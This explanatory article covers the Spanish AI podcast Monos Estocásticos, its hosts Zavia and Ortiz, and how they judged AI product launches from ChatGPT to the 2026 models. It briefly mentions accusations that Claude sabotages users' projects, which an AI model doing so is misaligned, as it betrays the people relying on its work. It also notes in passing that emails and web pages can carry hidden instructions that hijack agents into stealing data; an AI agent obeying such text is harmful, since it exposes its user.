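# Matías S. Zavia and Monos Estocásticos on generative AI hype and product launches

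## Who are Zavia and Ortiz, and how does their podcast cover a new AI product?

Monos Estocásticos ("Stochastic Monkeys") is a Spanish-language news podcast about artificial intelligence, with a good deal of comedy, that Matías S. Zavia and Antonio Ortiz present from Málaga, Spain. In new episodes each Thursday, they go through what AI companies have released or announced, explain the technical part to listeners who may have no background, and give their opinions. Pod Engine's directory entry, *monos estocásticos*, dates the first episode to 15 January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and counts 190 episodes by 5 November 2026.

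The size of the audience is harder to measure. Pod Engine recorded 165,749 YouTube views in July 2025, but that figure excludes people who listen in podcast apps. Podnews' *monos estocásticos* lists an average rating of 4.6 from 254 votes.

### The hosts

Zavia is a technology journalist. Xataka On, the English edition of the large Spanish technology site Xataka, lists him as an aerospace and energy journalist and credits him with 256 articles. Artificial intelligence is not his main beat. Xataka On's *Matías S. Zavia* lists headlines from early July 2024 about exoplanet weather, lunar samples, delays at the ITER fusion reactor and a Chinese company that launched a rocket by mistake near a large city. Another headline, about AI's electricity use, describes a Google plan for AI companies to use a thousandth of the power.

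Zavia previously wrote for Gizmodo en Español, where a small staff wrote original stories and adapted pieces from the English-language Gizmodo. The site closed on 29 August 2023 and switched to automatic translation, according to a Verge report excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023). Zavia broke the news on social media, adding that "an AI took my job, literally", as quoted in MediaPost's *Gizmodo Replaces Staff Of Its Spanish-Language Site With AI*. MediaPost noted that some of the translated articles started in Spanish and then abruptly changed language, under a disclaimer about the nuances of machine translation.

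Losing the job doesn't really explain all of Zavia's doubts about AI, because the podcast was already seven months old when it happened. But the experience did give him a close view of a company using an AI product before the product could do the work.

Zavia has a second podcast, *Cupertino, podcast sobre Apple*, with Barredo and Jiménez. They promise an independent view of Apple, free of fandom, and were still releasing episodes in February 2026. The notes to an early 2023 episode, *macacos con mac*, ask listeners to subscribe to the new AI podcast. The episode also discussed whether Apple could turn Siri into something like ChatGPT. According to the same notes, Zavia's recommendation of a Huawei monitor the week before had made it sell out, and he had since broken a monitor of his own, though he insisted it broke by itself. Before he had an AI podcast, Zavia was already practicing consumer-gadget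 journalism, in which reviewers take products home and use them.

Ortiz comes from the business side of digital media. The me.sh profile *Antonio Ortiz Medina* reproduces his headline, which describes him as a creator and strategy director of digital media who now works as an analyst, writer, populariser and trainer in artificial intelligence. The profile also includes a social media post in which he takes a strategist's view of who gains when AI enters a workplace. Ortiz argued that employees who adopt AI on their own initiative keep the gain in productivity, but that once the organisation redesigns its processes, it takes the use of AI for granted.

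Ortiz's main written outlet is Error500, a free newsletter that comes out twice a week, according to Reletter's *Error500*. The motto under his name there translates as "we don't know much, we're muddling through". Recent issues discuss an invisible watermark that Anthropic announced for text written by its AI model, Claude, and a newspaper columnist whom Ortiz suspects of writing with Claude. In another issue, he revisits what he wrote about smart glasses in October 2024 and decides which points still hold. He and the newsletter publisher Halora Medios also publish a companion newsletter to the podcast, which has 30 issues according to Reletter's *monos estocásticos*.

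Ortiz uses AI products heavily himself. In *Adiós, correo electrónico, adiós*, Ortiz (2026) describes how he now reaches his inbox mainly through AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They summarise newsletters and tell him what he is waiting for from others. One messaged him on WhatsApp so that he would not miss a paid commission that had arrived by email. He warns that any incoming message might contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into stealing his information. He is still delegating more and more to it, and observes that you start by letting the agent notify you and end up letting it send messages for you.

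Zavia has the more obvious grievance and Ortiz the more elaborate set of agents, but that doesn't make Zavia the sceptic and Ortiz the believer. It would be a mistake to interpret their verdicts as if it did.

### The name

The podcast's name is a joke on "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* criticised the race to build ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means random, and the parrot is the model. The paper defines a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its vast training data, following probabilities about how those forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase caught on as a way to dismiss ChatGPT and similar models as fluent but empty.

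Zavia and Ortiz changed the parrots to monkeys and applied the definition to themselves. In the show's description, which Podnews reproduces, they promise to do everything that stochastic monkeys know how to do. They then repeat the parrot definition almost word for word, in Spanish and in the first person plural, saying that they stitch together forms they have observed in their own vast training data. They leave out the clause about meaning, which made the original definition an accusation. The rest fairly describes what Zavia and Ortiz do, which is read the news all week and talk about it on a Thursday.

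So the name doesn't commit the hosts to the view that language models understand nothing, or to the opposite view. One could read it as modesty, or as a dig at the critics, because we can't conclude much about a machine from a description that also fits two podcasters in Málaga. By late 2026 the name fit the contents rather oddly, since the hosts were covering news that was hard to reconcile with a strict parrot theory. In monos estocásticos' *Una IA demuestra la hipótesis de Riemann*, the episode of 26 November 2026, they described a "historic week" that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic working with Claude. They also gave a chapter to whether AIs have feelings.

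### An episode from start to finish

The monos estocásticos episode *Claude trae un avance criptográfico clave*, dated 3 December 2026, is the fifteenth of the fifth season and runs for an hour and a half. Zavia opens by welcoming listeners to the favourite podcast of people who love Cruzcampo, a mass-market Spanish beer. He reports that Belgian scientists have used AI to make alcohol-free beer taste like the original, and jokes that we are one step away from Cruzcampo tasting of beer too. Ortiz replies at length about chips with mayonnaise.

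The opening follows a fixed form. Zavia says the show is the favourite podcast of a particular person, and Ortiz picks up the name with mock solemnity before gradually turning to AI. On 26 November the person was Marcos Llorente, a footballer then in the news for feeding his daughter caviar. On 15 October, in the episode *ANTHROPIC EN JAQUE*, it was a Peruvian local politician with the given names Hitler Mussolini.

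The hosts' digressions can include serious opinions, which a listener who skips the comedy to get to the news would miss. In the October opening, Ortiz got from the politician's stained football shirt to a spying case at OpenAI. He argued that people had expected the dangers of AI to involve high geopolitics and systems beyond human understanding, but the case involved a man with a 14-dollar listening device from AliExpress, and everything had turned out more prosaic and shabbier than anyone had imagined. He then made the same point about deepfakes, the AI forgeries that were supposed to swing elections. OpenAI had let it be known that it asked its own models what the device was, and Zavia remarked that the company never wastes a chance to do marketing.

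In the December episode, the hosts turn from the beer to restaurant menus with AI-generated pictures and supermarkets that set personalised prices. They then spend six chapters on the main story, a rumoured advance by Anthropic in cryptography. Several of these chapters are purely explanatory, with a sudoku to help explain why some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. The hosts assess the news after this explanation, in a chapter on Anthropic, hype and the company's 14-day pause in training its next model. They go on to discuss accusations that Claude sabotages users' projects, and then banned accounts and service outages.

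Ergo, a new open model from Amazon (one that users can download and run themselves), gets a single chapter, fairly late in the episode. The next segment is a practical one sponsored by the chip maker NVIDIA, called "La IA no se hace sola, hay que hacerla", roughly "AI doesn't make itself, someone has to make it". That week the hosts set up OpenBot, a system of agents, on their own computer, using LM Studio and one of the Qwen models. They discussed Ergo as news, but installing OpenBot gave them evidence that a press release can't, even if NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome.

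The episode closes with a segment called "Puerta grande o enfermería" ("main gate or infirmary"), in which the hosts judge a handful of news items as triumphs or failures. The phrase comes from bullfighting, where the crowd carries a triumphant bullfighter out through the main gate and a gored one goes to the infirmary. Regular listeners use the phrase too. Rephonic's *monos estocásticos* includes a five-star review titled "Puerta Grande para Monos Estocásticos".

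On 3 December the items were Uber and an AI song, agents that work through the holidays, facial recognition in Bunnings hardware stores, and a proposal to give Claude telescopes and time to contemplate the universe. None of these is an ordinary product launch. A verdict might concern taste in the case of Uber and the AI song, working life in the case of the agents, and surveillance in the case of facial recognition. So "main gate" can mean that the hosts enjoyed an idea, without implying that it works, and with only two options, they can't call something promising and return to it in six months. Their reasons are more useful than the verdict. A song about the week's main story follows the verdicts, in this case "Se ha roto el cifrado" ("The encryption is broken").

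The running order varies. The 26 November chapter list has no "Puerta grande", only GTA VI, the Riemann proof, Nvidia's chief executive and a long stretch on jobs and agents. The hosts have another label that serves as a verdict, "startups tróspidas", which they apply to AI start-ups with outlandish products. "Tróspido" is Spanish slang for bizarre. They are judging the idea, so they don't need to try the product first.

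Some ordinary terms also come up whenever the two discuss a launch. Hype, which they leave in English, is expectation that exceeds the evidence for what a product can do. The nearest Spanish word is "humo" (smoke), and a "vendehúmos" (smoke seller) is someone who makes empty promises. A demo is a product demonstration that the company has chosen and staged. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models.

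In their notes for a 2025 episode on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the hosts promised to say what works, what doesn't and how to use it without risk, "y sin humo" ("and without smoke", meaning hype). Their notes of 15 October 2026 instead describe Google's Gemini 4 Argon as once again a contender for the lead among the best models, and Claude Haiku 5.5 as a competent model at ten cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for use. A model's competitive position and price are useful to know, but they don't show how well it works in everyday use, which is what the hosts promised to cover for Atlas.

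### What the record consists of

Readers can check what Zavia or Ortiz thought of a product in the audio, the show notes and, for many episodes, an automatic transcript. Listening to the audio can answer most questions, but the three autumn episodes described here last between 77 and 91 minutes, and 190 episodes of that length would total more than 250 hours.

Show notes are quick to search and contain opinions of a sort, but the chapter titles don't identify a speaker. Rephonic preserves a 2025 title in which version 2 of Magnific, an image tool from the company Freepik, "es la hostia", a vulgar way to call it superb. That could be Zavia's view or Ortiz's, or whoever typed up the list may have just chosen a lively phrase.

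The transcripts only partly solve this. Pod Engine has them for 111 of the 190 episodes. Cuonda, the podcast network that hosts the show, prints the speaker's name beside each turn in the three autumn episodes, but it used three different layouts within seven weeks, which suggests that nobody has settled on one tool. The software also gets names wrong. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, becomes "Samalban", ChatGPT becomes "HGPT", and the drug Ozempic becomes "los Zempick". These errors matter because product names are what a reader would search for.

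Speakers are harder to identify in transcripts on other sites. StationLM's transcript of *monos estocásticos* is a half-translated mixture of English and Spanish that opens without naming the speaker. The greeting identifies him as Zavia, because it calls the show the favourite podcast of the jury in Elon Musk's case against Altman, and he uses the same formula in all three labelled episodes. Later in the conversation there is no such formula, though it helps when one host addresses the other by name. Without such a clue, an unlabelled remark can safely be attributed only to the pair.

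Even the transcripts' speaker labels need some care. In the 3 December transcript, a turn under Zavia's name begins with "Mati", which is what Ortiz calls him. The software may have attributed Ortiz's words to Zavia, but more likely it mistranscribed "a mí" ("me") at the start of a story about being taken to eat chips with cockles in Belgium. In a discussion of a new model, a misattributed turn would credit the wrong host with praising it.

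Transcripts also don't mark irony. In the same opening, Ortiz moves on from the beer to imagine the Belgians doing the same for chips with mayonnaise. If those came out tasting the same, he says, it would probably be the best invention since Ozempic. This reads as high praise in a transcript, but he is joking about a snack that nobody has made.

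## How did they receive the launches of 2023 to 2025, from ChatGPT to Sora and Gemini?

The written record is thinnest for the launches that first made AI a popular subject. A search by product and month found no verdict attributed to Zavia or Ortiz from the time of launch on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Midjourney, the first Gemini or Sora. The recordings presumably contain several. Without them, we can work out what each company showed and what could have misled people, but we can't tell whether the hosts were misled.

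### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Midjourney

The podcast didn't exist when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Zavia and Ortiz never had to decide on air whether an unknown chatbot would matter. They started a podcast about AI six weeks later, which suggests they thought people would want to hear about the subject, but is weaker evidence of what they thought of ChatGPT itself.

GPT-4, the next model in ChatGPT, was the first big OpenAI launch they could cover as it happened. Tec de Monterrey's *GPT-4* dates it to 14 March 2023. By then ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, according to The Economist's *Is GPT-4 the dawn of true artificial intelligence?*, which noted that GPT-4 wrote more naturally than before and could now take photos as input. Techlife News' *WHAT CAN CHATGPT MAKER'S NEW AI MODEL GPT-4 DO?* (2023) added that it could work out tax deductions and answer questions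 like a Shakespearean pirate, but that it still made reasoning errors and "hallucinated", meaning that it stated invented facts as true. Its main weakness was therefore public knowledge within days, so reviewers could mention it without inside information.

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4's image input in March, but ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait until the autumn for it. GPT-4 otherwise did roughly what OpenAI had shown, and then better models overtook it. Threevector reported that OpenAI would replace GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 30 April 2025.

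Midjourney, which generates images from text, released its fifth version in the same week as GPT-4. Within two weeks, a fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had fooled a great many people. Midjourney depended less on staged demos than the other products here because most of its users worked in shared chat channels, where anyone could see the failed images alongside the good ones. By the end of the year, Midjourney was ordinary enough that TheWrap used one of its images at the top of *Google's Gemini Marketing Trick*, an article complaining about exaggeration in AI.

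The closest thing to a dated reaction from either host in 2023 is Zavia's August remark that an AI had taken his job. He was talking about machine translation at Gizmodo, so the remark is hardly a review of any of these launches.

### Gemini and its edited video

Google introduced Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, on 6 December 2023. In a video that went viral, someone draws squiggly lines that turn into a duck and asks what the model sees. A voice answers almost at once, and the conversation continues as if the model were watching the table.

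For the Gemini demo video, Google had given the model still images and typed text, as TheWrap explained, and had sped up the replies. The video's description disclosed the shorter waiting times and trimmed answers. The use of still images and typed text came out through a Bloomberg report, which TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* relayed.

Those edits matter because a person who picks the right still frame has already solved part of the task. The clearest case is a trick where someone hides a ball under a cup and swaps the cups. A reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the real prompt included the answers to the first two swaps and a way to write down the ball's position. The model only had to continue the pattern for the third. That's a respectable result, but continuing a written pattern is a different ability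 from following a ball by eye.

Five days after the launch, Google vice-president Sissie Hsiao insisted that the video was "completely real", though shortened in parts (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Her claim is defensible if she meant that the model produced the answers. But viewers were excited about the live conversation, which Google had staged.

The benchmark results had a similar problem. Google's headline figure was 90.0% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini reasoned through each question 32 times and took the majority answer when enough attempts agreed, while GPT-4 gave a single answer after five worked examples. Google's technical report also compared the two models under the same conditions, and the leader depended on the method. GPT-4 won by 86.4% to 83.7% with five examples each, and Gemini won by 90.0% to 87.3%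 with 32 attempts each.

Assembly's *Google faces backlash for fabricating AI interactivity* judged Gemini's real image recognition to be roughly level with GPT-4's, and noted that Ultra, the version probably used in the video, wasn't available yet. Google released Ultra to paying users in February 2024. In May 2025 it let anyone with a recent phone point the camera at something and talk to Gemini about it, which is more or less what the video had pretended to show. That November, in *Una nueva era con Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called the new Gemini the best model in the world at understanding text, images and sound together. They run Google's AI work and had an interest in saying so, but Gemini had certainly become one of the leading models. Dismissing Google over the duck was a worse mistake than believing the video and being about eighteen months early.

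### Sora

OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, in February 2024, ten weeks after the Gemini video, and took more care over disclosure than Google had. OpenAI's *Crear vídeo a partir de text*, the Catalan version of the announcement, opens with a notice that Sora generated every clip on the page without modification. The clips could last up to a minute and were startling for the time. They included a woman in a leather jacket walking through neon-lit Tokyo, woolly mammoths in the snow, and two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee.

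Sora starts with something that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps until a video is left. It divides the video into small patches and treats them much as a language model treats fragments of words. Because it works on many frames at once, a character can leave the picture and come back looking the same, which earlier systems struggled with.

OpenAI also published some of Sora's failures. Wolf pups appear from nowhere, and archaeologists dig up a plastic chair that changes shape. A character might bite a biscuit and leave no mark. The company still ended the announcement by describing Sora as a foundation for models that understand and simulate the real world, and called that ability an important milestone toward AGI.

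"Without modification" also leaves open how many clips OpenAI threw away. Only safety testers and a selection of artists and film-makers had access, so a podcaster could judge the clips but not the product. Some of those film-makers, the Toronto group shy kids, made the short film *Air Head* with Sora. They cleaned up shots by hand and later estimated that they had generated about 300 times as much footage as they used, a ratio that would have been useful to know in February.

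When OpenAI finally released Sora in December 2024, its videos could be at most 20 seconds long, and people in the European Union, including Zavia and Ortiz, had to wait until the end of February 2025 to use it. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), an artist with early access thought it best suited to short artistic pieces, commercials and experiments, and still had many doubts.

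Sora 2 followed in the autumn of 2025 with a social app that Newport compared to TikTok in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*. The videos were now impressively realistic, even when a user asked for a man riding a horse on top of another horse. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that the app quickly reached the top of Apple's App Store, and blamed it for a growing share of "AI slop", content made purely to attract attention. 404 Media's *Sora* collects grimmer headlines, including ones about copyright infringement that OpenAI couldn't fix, videos of women being strangled, and a "Sora disaster" at Disney.

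OpenAI then gave up on Sora. The artist Alessandro Bavari gave the retirement date as 26 April 2026 in a note to a farewell video, *SOLID LIGHT FROM SPACE* (2026), which he made from Sora scraps he had abandoned. He expected to miss the six fingers and three legs, but had already moved on to a rival, Seedance, which he thought had reached a very high level. The February 2024 clips therefore gave a fair idea of where AI video was going but little indication of whether OpenAI had a lasting product. A verdict of "impressive" at the time has to be judged separately on each question.

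### The "wall" of November 2024

In November 2024 the hosts devoted an episode to whether AI was "hitting a wall". They compared two accounts that, as usually told, could hardly both be true. One was that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived. The other was that scaling up models with more data and computing power no longer brought the improvements that had produced GPT-4.

Asked that month what he was excited about for 2025, Sam Altman answered "AGI". Meanwhile, reporters were hearing that the next generation of large models had disappointed the companies training them. Benzinga reported that the investor Marc Andreessen had talked on a podcast about AI capabilities slowing down.

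Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. His was the most awkward statement for the optimists, because he had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and done as much as anyone to persuade the field that bigger models would keep getting better. He argued that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that researchers were back in an "age of wonder and discovery", looking for the next thing to scale.

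Sutskever had a stake in the claim. He had left OpenAI that year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, with Andreessen's firm among the investors. A start-up like that can't outspend Google on computers, so it does better if new ideas count for more than size. But he was also admitting a limit to the approach that had made his name, and his claim was narrower than the headlines, since he didn't think AI had stopped improving.

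Diminishing returns were also no surprise. In DeepMind's 2022 estimate of how error falls with scale, doubling a model's size cuts the part of the error that depends on size by only about a fifth. The next doubling cuts what remains by another fifth and costs twice as much. Improvement doesn't stop abruptly at any point on that curve, but a company can find that the next doubling isn't worth the money well before the curve flattens.

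No attributed quotation shows which side Zavia or Ortiz took, if either did. Ortiz returned to Sutskever in September 2026, in an issue of Error500 that Reletter lists as "Qué vio Ilya" ("What Ilya saw"). The phrase is an old joke about what Sutskever might have seen inside OpenAI before he took part in Altman's brief removal in November 2023. Ortiz begins with a line from Saul Bellow about a paranoiac who may really have people conspiring against him, and admits that conspiracy theories attract him more and more. It would be reckless to infer a 2024 position on scaling from this.

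The wall story soon looked wrong. OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In December it announced a successor, o3, which scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had managed about 5%, though it used a great deal of computing power. Progress now came from having models practise on problems with checkable answers and then spend longer thinking about each new one. This was a new thing to scale, so Sutskever's narrow point held up fairly well, but the popular version, that AI as a whole had stalled, was wrong.

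In November 2024 no model could do most intellectual work at a human level, so AGI hadn't arrived by any ordinary definition. But the people who announced it too early were less wrong about the direction of AI than those who said progress had hit a wall. Pod Engine lists an episode of the podcast from 29 October 2026 about an OpenAI model overturning the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

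### Atlas, "sin humo"

ChatGPT Atlas is the first launch for which the written record contains something about how the hosts approached it. OpenAI released the browser on 21 October 2025, at first only for Mac. Atlas put ChatGPT beside every web page and, for paying users, added an agent that could click through sites and carry out tasks.

According to the episode notes on Rephonic, the episode covers what works, what doesn't and how to avoid the risks, "sin humo" (without hype). The notes also place Atlas in a wider argument about agents and how Google's strategy conflicts with its advertising business. A browser that answers questions or does the shopping gives people fewer reasons to look at search ads, so Google had something to lose even if Atlas turned out to be mediocre.

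The episode's title pairs Atlas with "the ghosts that Andrej Karpathy talks about". In an interview a few days before the launch, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had argued that language models resemble ghosts more than animals because they are trained to imitate what people have written. He also expected useful agents to take about a decade. This made him an obvious contrast to OpenAI, which was selling an agent that week, but we can't tell from the title how far either host agreed with him.

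How to use Atlas without risk was the hardest of the three things to explain. A web page can hide instructions for an agent just as an email can. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, called this "a frontier, unsolved security problem" the week Atlas launched. The company offered a mode in which the agent browses logged out of the user's accounts, but that rules out much of what people want an agent for, such as buying things or answering email.

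## Which products of 2026 won them over, and on what evidence?

The hosts' reasons are much easier to follow in 2026 because several spring episodes have transcripts, and the two use each other's names often enough to show who gave most of the longer opinions. Their enthusiasm for a product might rest on their own use of it, a company demo, a benchmark score or other users' reports, and these aren't equally good evidence.

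### Genie 3

Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates a world from a description or a picture and lets the user walk around in it. It produces the view frame by frame in response to the controls, as a video game would. Google first showed it in August 2025 and opened it to some subscribers at the end of January 2026. The hosts discussed it at length soon afterwards. Video Highlight's *Hay algo que Genie 3 no puede imaginar*, a machine summary of the episode, doesn't distinguish between the two speakers.

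They liked that nobody builds the world in advance. One of them compared it to the pretend games of childhood. A user could be a packet of cigarettes, and the model would give it believable physics. Users could also put their cat into a simulation of their home.

Only people in the United States could use it, and only on Google's most expensive plan, at about 250 dollars a month. The hosts raised this as a drawback, but it also limited what they could know. From Málaga they could watch Google's demos and American users' clips, but they apparently couldn't try it themselves.

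Investors reacted to the same clips. The day after Google opened access to Genie 3, Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, lost more than a fifth of its market value. Roblox and Take-Two, the company behind Grand Theft Auto, fell too. Games executives then defended their industry, and the hosts thought they either understood how much goes into a game besides scenery or were underestimating AI. The fall in share prices doesn't show which, since most sellers had presumably never tried the product either.

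Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, objected that games need persistence, so that things stay where the player left them. The hosts explained the technical problem behind this objection, and that explanation is the best part of their coverage. In an ordinary game, a tree is an entry in a file, and the engine redraws it whenever the player comes back. In Genie 3, the tree exists only in the frames still in the model's context, which is the material it can use to generate the next frame. Once those frames drop out, the model has to invent something plausible, and users were reporting that trees disappeared. Keeping every frame is hardly practical, because an hour of play at 24 frames per second produces 86,400 images, whereas a few lines of ordinary code would fix the tree in place permanently.

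Google's own figures support them. It had put the model's visual memory at about a minute, and it limited each session to 60 seconds.

The hosts also objected that the same actions in Genie 3 can lead to different results, whereas players want to make progress under rules they can learn. They discussed a compromise, proposed by Tim Sweeney of Epic Games (the maker of Fortnite) and others, in which a conventional engine keeps track of the world and AI does some of the rest. They were more hopeful about uses outside games, such as letting viewers wander around inside a series like *Game of Thrones* or having robots practise in simulated rooms when real data is scarce. They credited the Spanish AI populariser Carlos Santana with the idea of a biology lesson from the point of view of a sperm cell.

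One of the hosts thought Genie 3 was closer to a reality simulator than to a break with existing generative AI, though it might seem to answer Yann LeCun's criticism of language models. LeCun, a pioneer of the field, argues that they will never reach human-like intelligence because they have no model of how the world works. The hosts also repeated a rumour that Genie 3 needs a whole chip for each user, and mentioned an open competitor, LingBot-World.

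They were impressed, but they didn't think Google had replaced the games industry. They formed this view with little or no hands-on use, and they learned more from working out how the model retains a tree in memory than they would have from spending an afternoon playing as a packet of cigarettes.

### OpenAI's image model

In April 2026 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and the hosts could try this one. Google's image models, nicknamed Nano Banana, had led for months. In the episode of 23 April, transcribed in StationLM's *OpenAI tiene un arma inesperada para acabar con Anthropic* (2026), Ortiz said he would skip the capabilities and benchmarks in their script. Instead, he asked the model to show what the monos estocásticos YouTube page would look like if the show were about pistachios, the pelvic floor and gut microbes.

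The test is sillier than a benchmark but quite demanding, because Ortiz hadn't described any of the videos. The model had to make up the titles and covers and draw them legibly. Zavia noticed that the imaginary pistachio channel had almost 30,000 subscribers, while their real one had about 5,000.

Ortiz ranked the model first. He thought its advantage came from being part of ChatGPT, where it can plan a picture before drawing it. But for evocative or more abstract images, he placed it slightly behind Flux and Midjourney, at least in his first tests. He also worried about how well it faked screenshots, because a friend had recently used WhatsApp screenshots as evidence in a legal dispute.

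That verdict is useful because it differs for an illustrator and an office worker. But it rests on a few prompts by one person, who published the one that made a good joke. StationLM's automatic summary of the episode is unreliable. It attributes the praise to DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model from 2023, and calls Claude Opus 4.7 "Claude 3.5 Opus", a model Anthropic never released.

### From Claude to GPT-5.5 in two weeks

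Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 that same week, and Zavia had been using it heavily in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. He considered it a very good advance in reasoning, but he found that the results were often worse because Anthropic now let the model decide how long to reason before it answered.

Ortiz had run into the same change while testing Opus 4.7 with a joke. His first test for any new model, suggested by a listener, is to ask why it's funny to say "¿te da cuen?" to Qwen, the Chinese model. The phrase belonged to Chiquito de la Calzada, a comedian from Málaga, and the pun works only by sound, so explaining it requires knowledge of old Spanish pop culture. Ortiz wanted Opus 4.7 to think as hard as it could about the question, but found that he could no longer make it do so. He told listeners about the missing control but didn't say whether Claude had explained the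 joke.

He accepted that Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor in Anthropic's published benchmarks. He also cited a test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who gave the model 1,000 words of unpublished text and asked who had written them. Opus 4.7 named the author, while other models guessed wrongly. But Ortiz found it pedantic, argumentative and too quick to decide that a job was finished. Zavia rather liked this. He argued that an assistant that does exactly what you tell it is like an intern with no personality, and that a senior colleague should sometimes tell you your idea is silly.

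GPT-5.5 arrived the same week. In the episode of 30 April, transcribed in StationLM's *El poliamor explicado con OpenAI y Microsoft* (2026), Ortiz called it a let-down. He had expected OpenAI to be hiding something like Mythos, the powerful model that Anthropic had kept from general release. Instead he got a better version of ChatGPT, and he thought OpenAI was right to number it 5.5 and not 6.

Ortiz noticed that GPT-5.5 was better at the task he cares about most. When he reads a piece of news, he asks ChatGPT for more sources, for anyone who has contradicted it and for another opinion. He then compared his impression with the results on LM Arena, a site where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. GPT-5.5 was well behind Opus in web development, which Ortiz put down to voters mostly judging how pages looked. He thought the two models were very close overall,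 and that preferring one was a matter of "vibras" (vibes).

A week later, in the monos estocásticos episode *ChatGPT vuelve a ser mejor que Claude* ("ChatGPT is better than Claude again", 2026), Zavia said he had spent the whole previous day in Codex, OpenAI's agent, which had started as a programming tool. Claude had been failing for days, he kept hitting usage limits, and he hadn't liked Opus 4.7. He now found GPT-5.5 more capable in general. He knew others preferred Claude for designing interfaces, but he used these tools to check Slack messages, fill in spreadsheets and write reports and emails, work he described as marketing and communication. He would have moved to Codex altogether if he hadn't kept all his files in Claude.

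Ortiz theatrically announced that OpenAI was back in the lead. He was using Codex to manage his notes in Obsidian, an app that saves them as plain text files on his computer. The notes include 8,000 drafts for Error500, the podcast scripts, and read and unread papers. He could now search and work with them by meaning, and he called the combination of Codex and Obsidian a marvel.

Neither model had changed enough in a week to turn "very close" into "better again". The change was mainly in the service around them. Claude was unreliable, and Codex had become pleasant to use for work other than programming. The hosts took outages into account, which benchmark scores leave out. But their title is broader than their evidence, which came from two people with office jobs. It also doesn't contradict LM Arena, because voters there were judging web pages, which Zavia said he never makes.

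For products they hadn't used much, they relied on rankings. On 30 April they noted that DeepSeek's V4 ranked between first and third among open models, but about fourteenth to sixteenth once closed American models were included. A decent score alone didn't win them over. In May they agreed that Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was reasonable for its size and price, but one host used Grok only to find old tweets and could think of no other reason to open it.

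Personal testing can make almost anything look like a success. In the May episode, Zavia described asking ChatGPT Pro for advice when a relative had a stomach virus. It recommended small sips of rehydration fluid, and by morning the patient felt much better. Most people with a stomach virus improve that quickly anyway, so the recovery doesn't show that the advice helped. His spreadsheets are better evidence, because he can see whether they're right.

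### "Increíble" and "fantástico"

The praise grew stronger in September with monos estocásticos' *GPT-6 Astra increíble*, whose full title translates as "Incredible GPT-6 Astra: it uses our computer and brings the AGI from AliExpress". The reference to AliExpress, where people buy cheap imitations, undercuts the praise. The subtitle, "Es el computer use, amigo", names the feature that impressed them and adapts a notorious remark about the market by the former Spanish minister Rodrigo Rato. Computer use means that the model looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard itself. "Our computer" might mean the one in the studio or everyone's.

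Astra's scores were extraordinary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a series of small games that come without instructions. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, as saying that Astra had beaten the foundation's human benchmark for efficient play on 96% of levels.

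OpenAI chose that quotation, but Kamradt doesn't work for the company, and his result is better evidence for "incredible" than a demo would be. Still, a result on puzzle games doesn't show whether a model can complete an online tax return, which is closer to what excited the hosts.

Three weeks after that, monos estocásticos released *Claude Opus 5.5 es fantástico y trae una nueva era*, dated 1 October. The hosts described the new era as one of AI "with good taste and super cute". In the notes, they also called both Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 "una pasada" (amazing).

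Good taste is hard to benchmark. Scores for completed coding tasks don't measure it, but blind votes like those on LM Arena come closer.

Two weeks later, on 12 October, Meta introduced its Muse Wonder model, which beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several criteria in Meta's own tests, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Meta presenta nuevo modelo de IA* (2026). On 15 October, monos estocásticos published an episode subtitled "Meta's moment with Muse", whose title described Anthropic as in check and Meta as unstoppable.

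Meta's lead on several criteria in its own tests is weak support for that title, especially three days after the launch. Meta may have had a good week without having the best model, and that may be all "Meta's moment" means.

In the notes to the Monos Estocásticos episode *Instinct es el agente IA del momento*, from 24 September, the hosts called Jev very interesting but added "pero no nos flipemos" (but let's not get carried away). In the episode's title, they praised Instinct, an agent that sends alerts, for helping them make money and find Kalise ice cream.

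### Who pays

The show carries advertising, usually labelled "patrocinador" (sponsor) in its notes. Proton VPN sponsored the Instinct episode. Indexa Capital, a Spanish company that manages index funds, appears most often: in the Genie 3 episode, in May, on 1 October and in monos estocásticos' *Ram Altman es mala noticia para Apple* on 5 November. It waives fees on the first 15,000 euros for customers who use a link that identifies them as coming from the podcast. In May, both hosts said they used Indexa.

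Indexa points out that its customers can invest in the companies the podcast normally discusses, such as Meta, Amazon and Google. Someone who owns all of them through an index has little reason to promote one over another, so this is less of a conflict of interest than it might sound.

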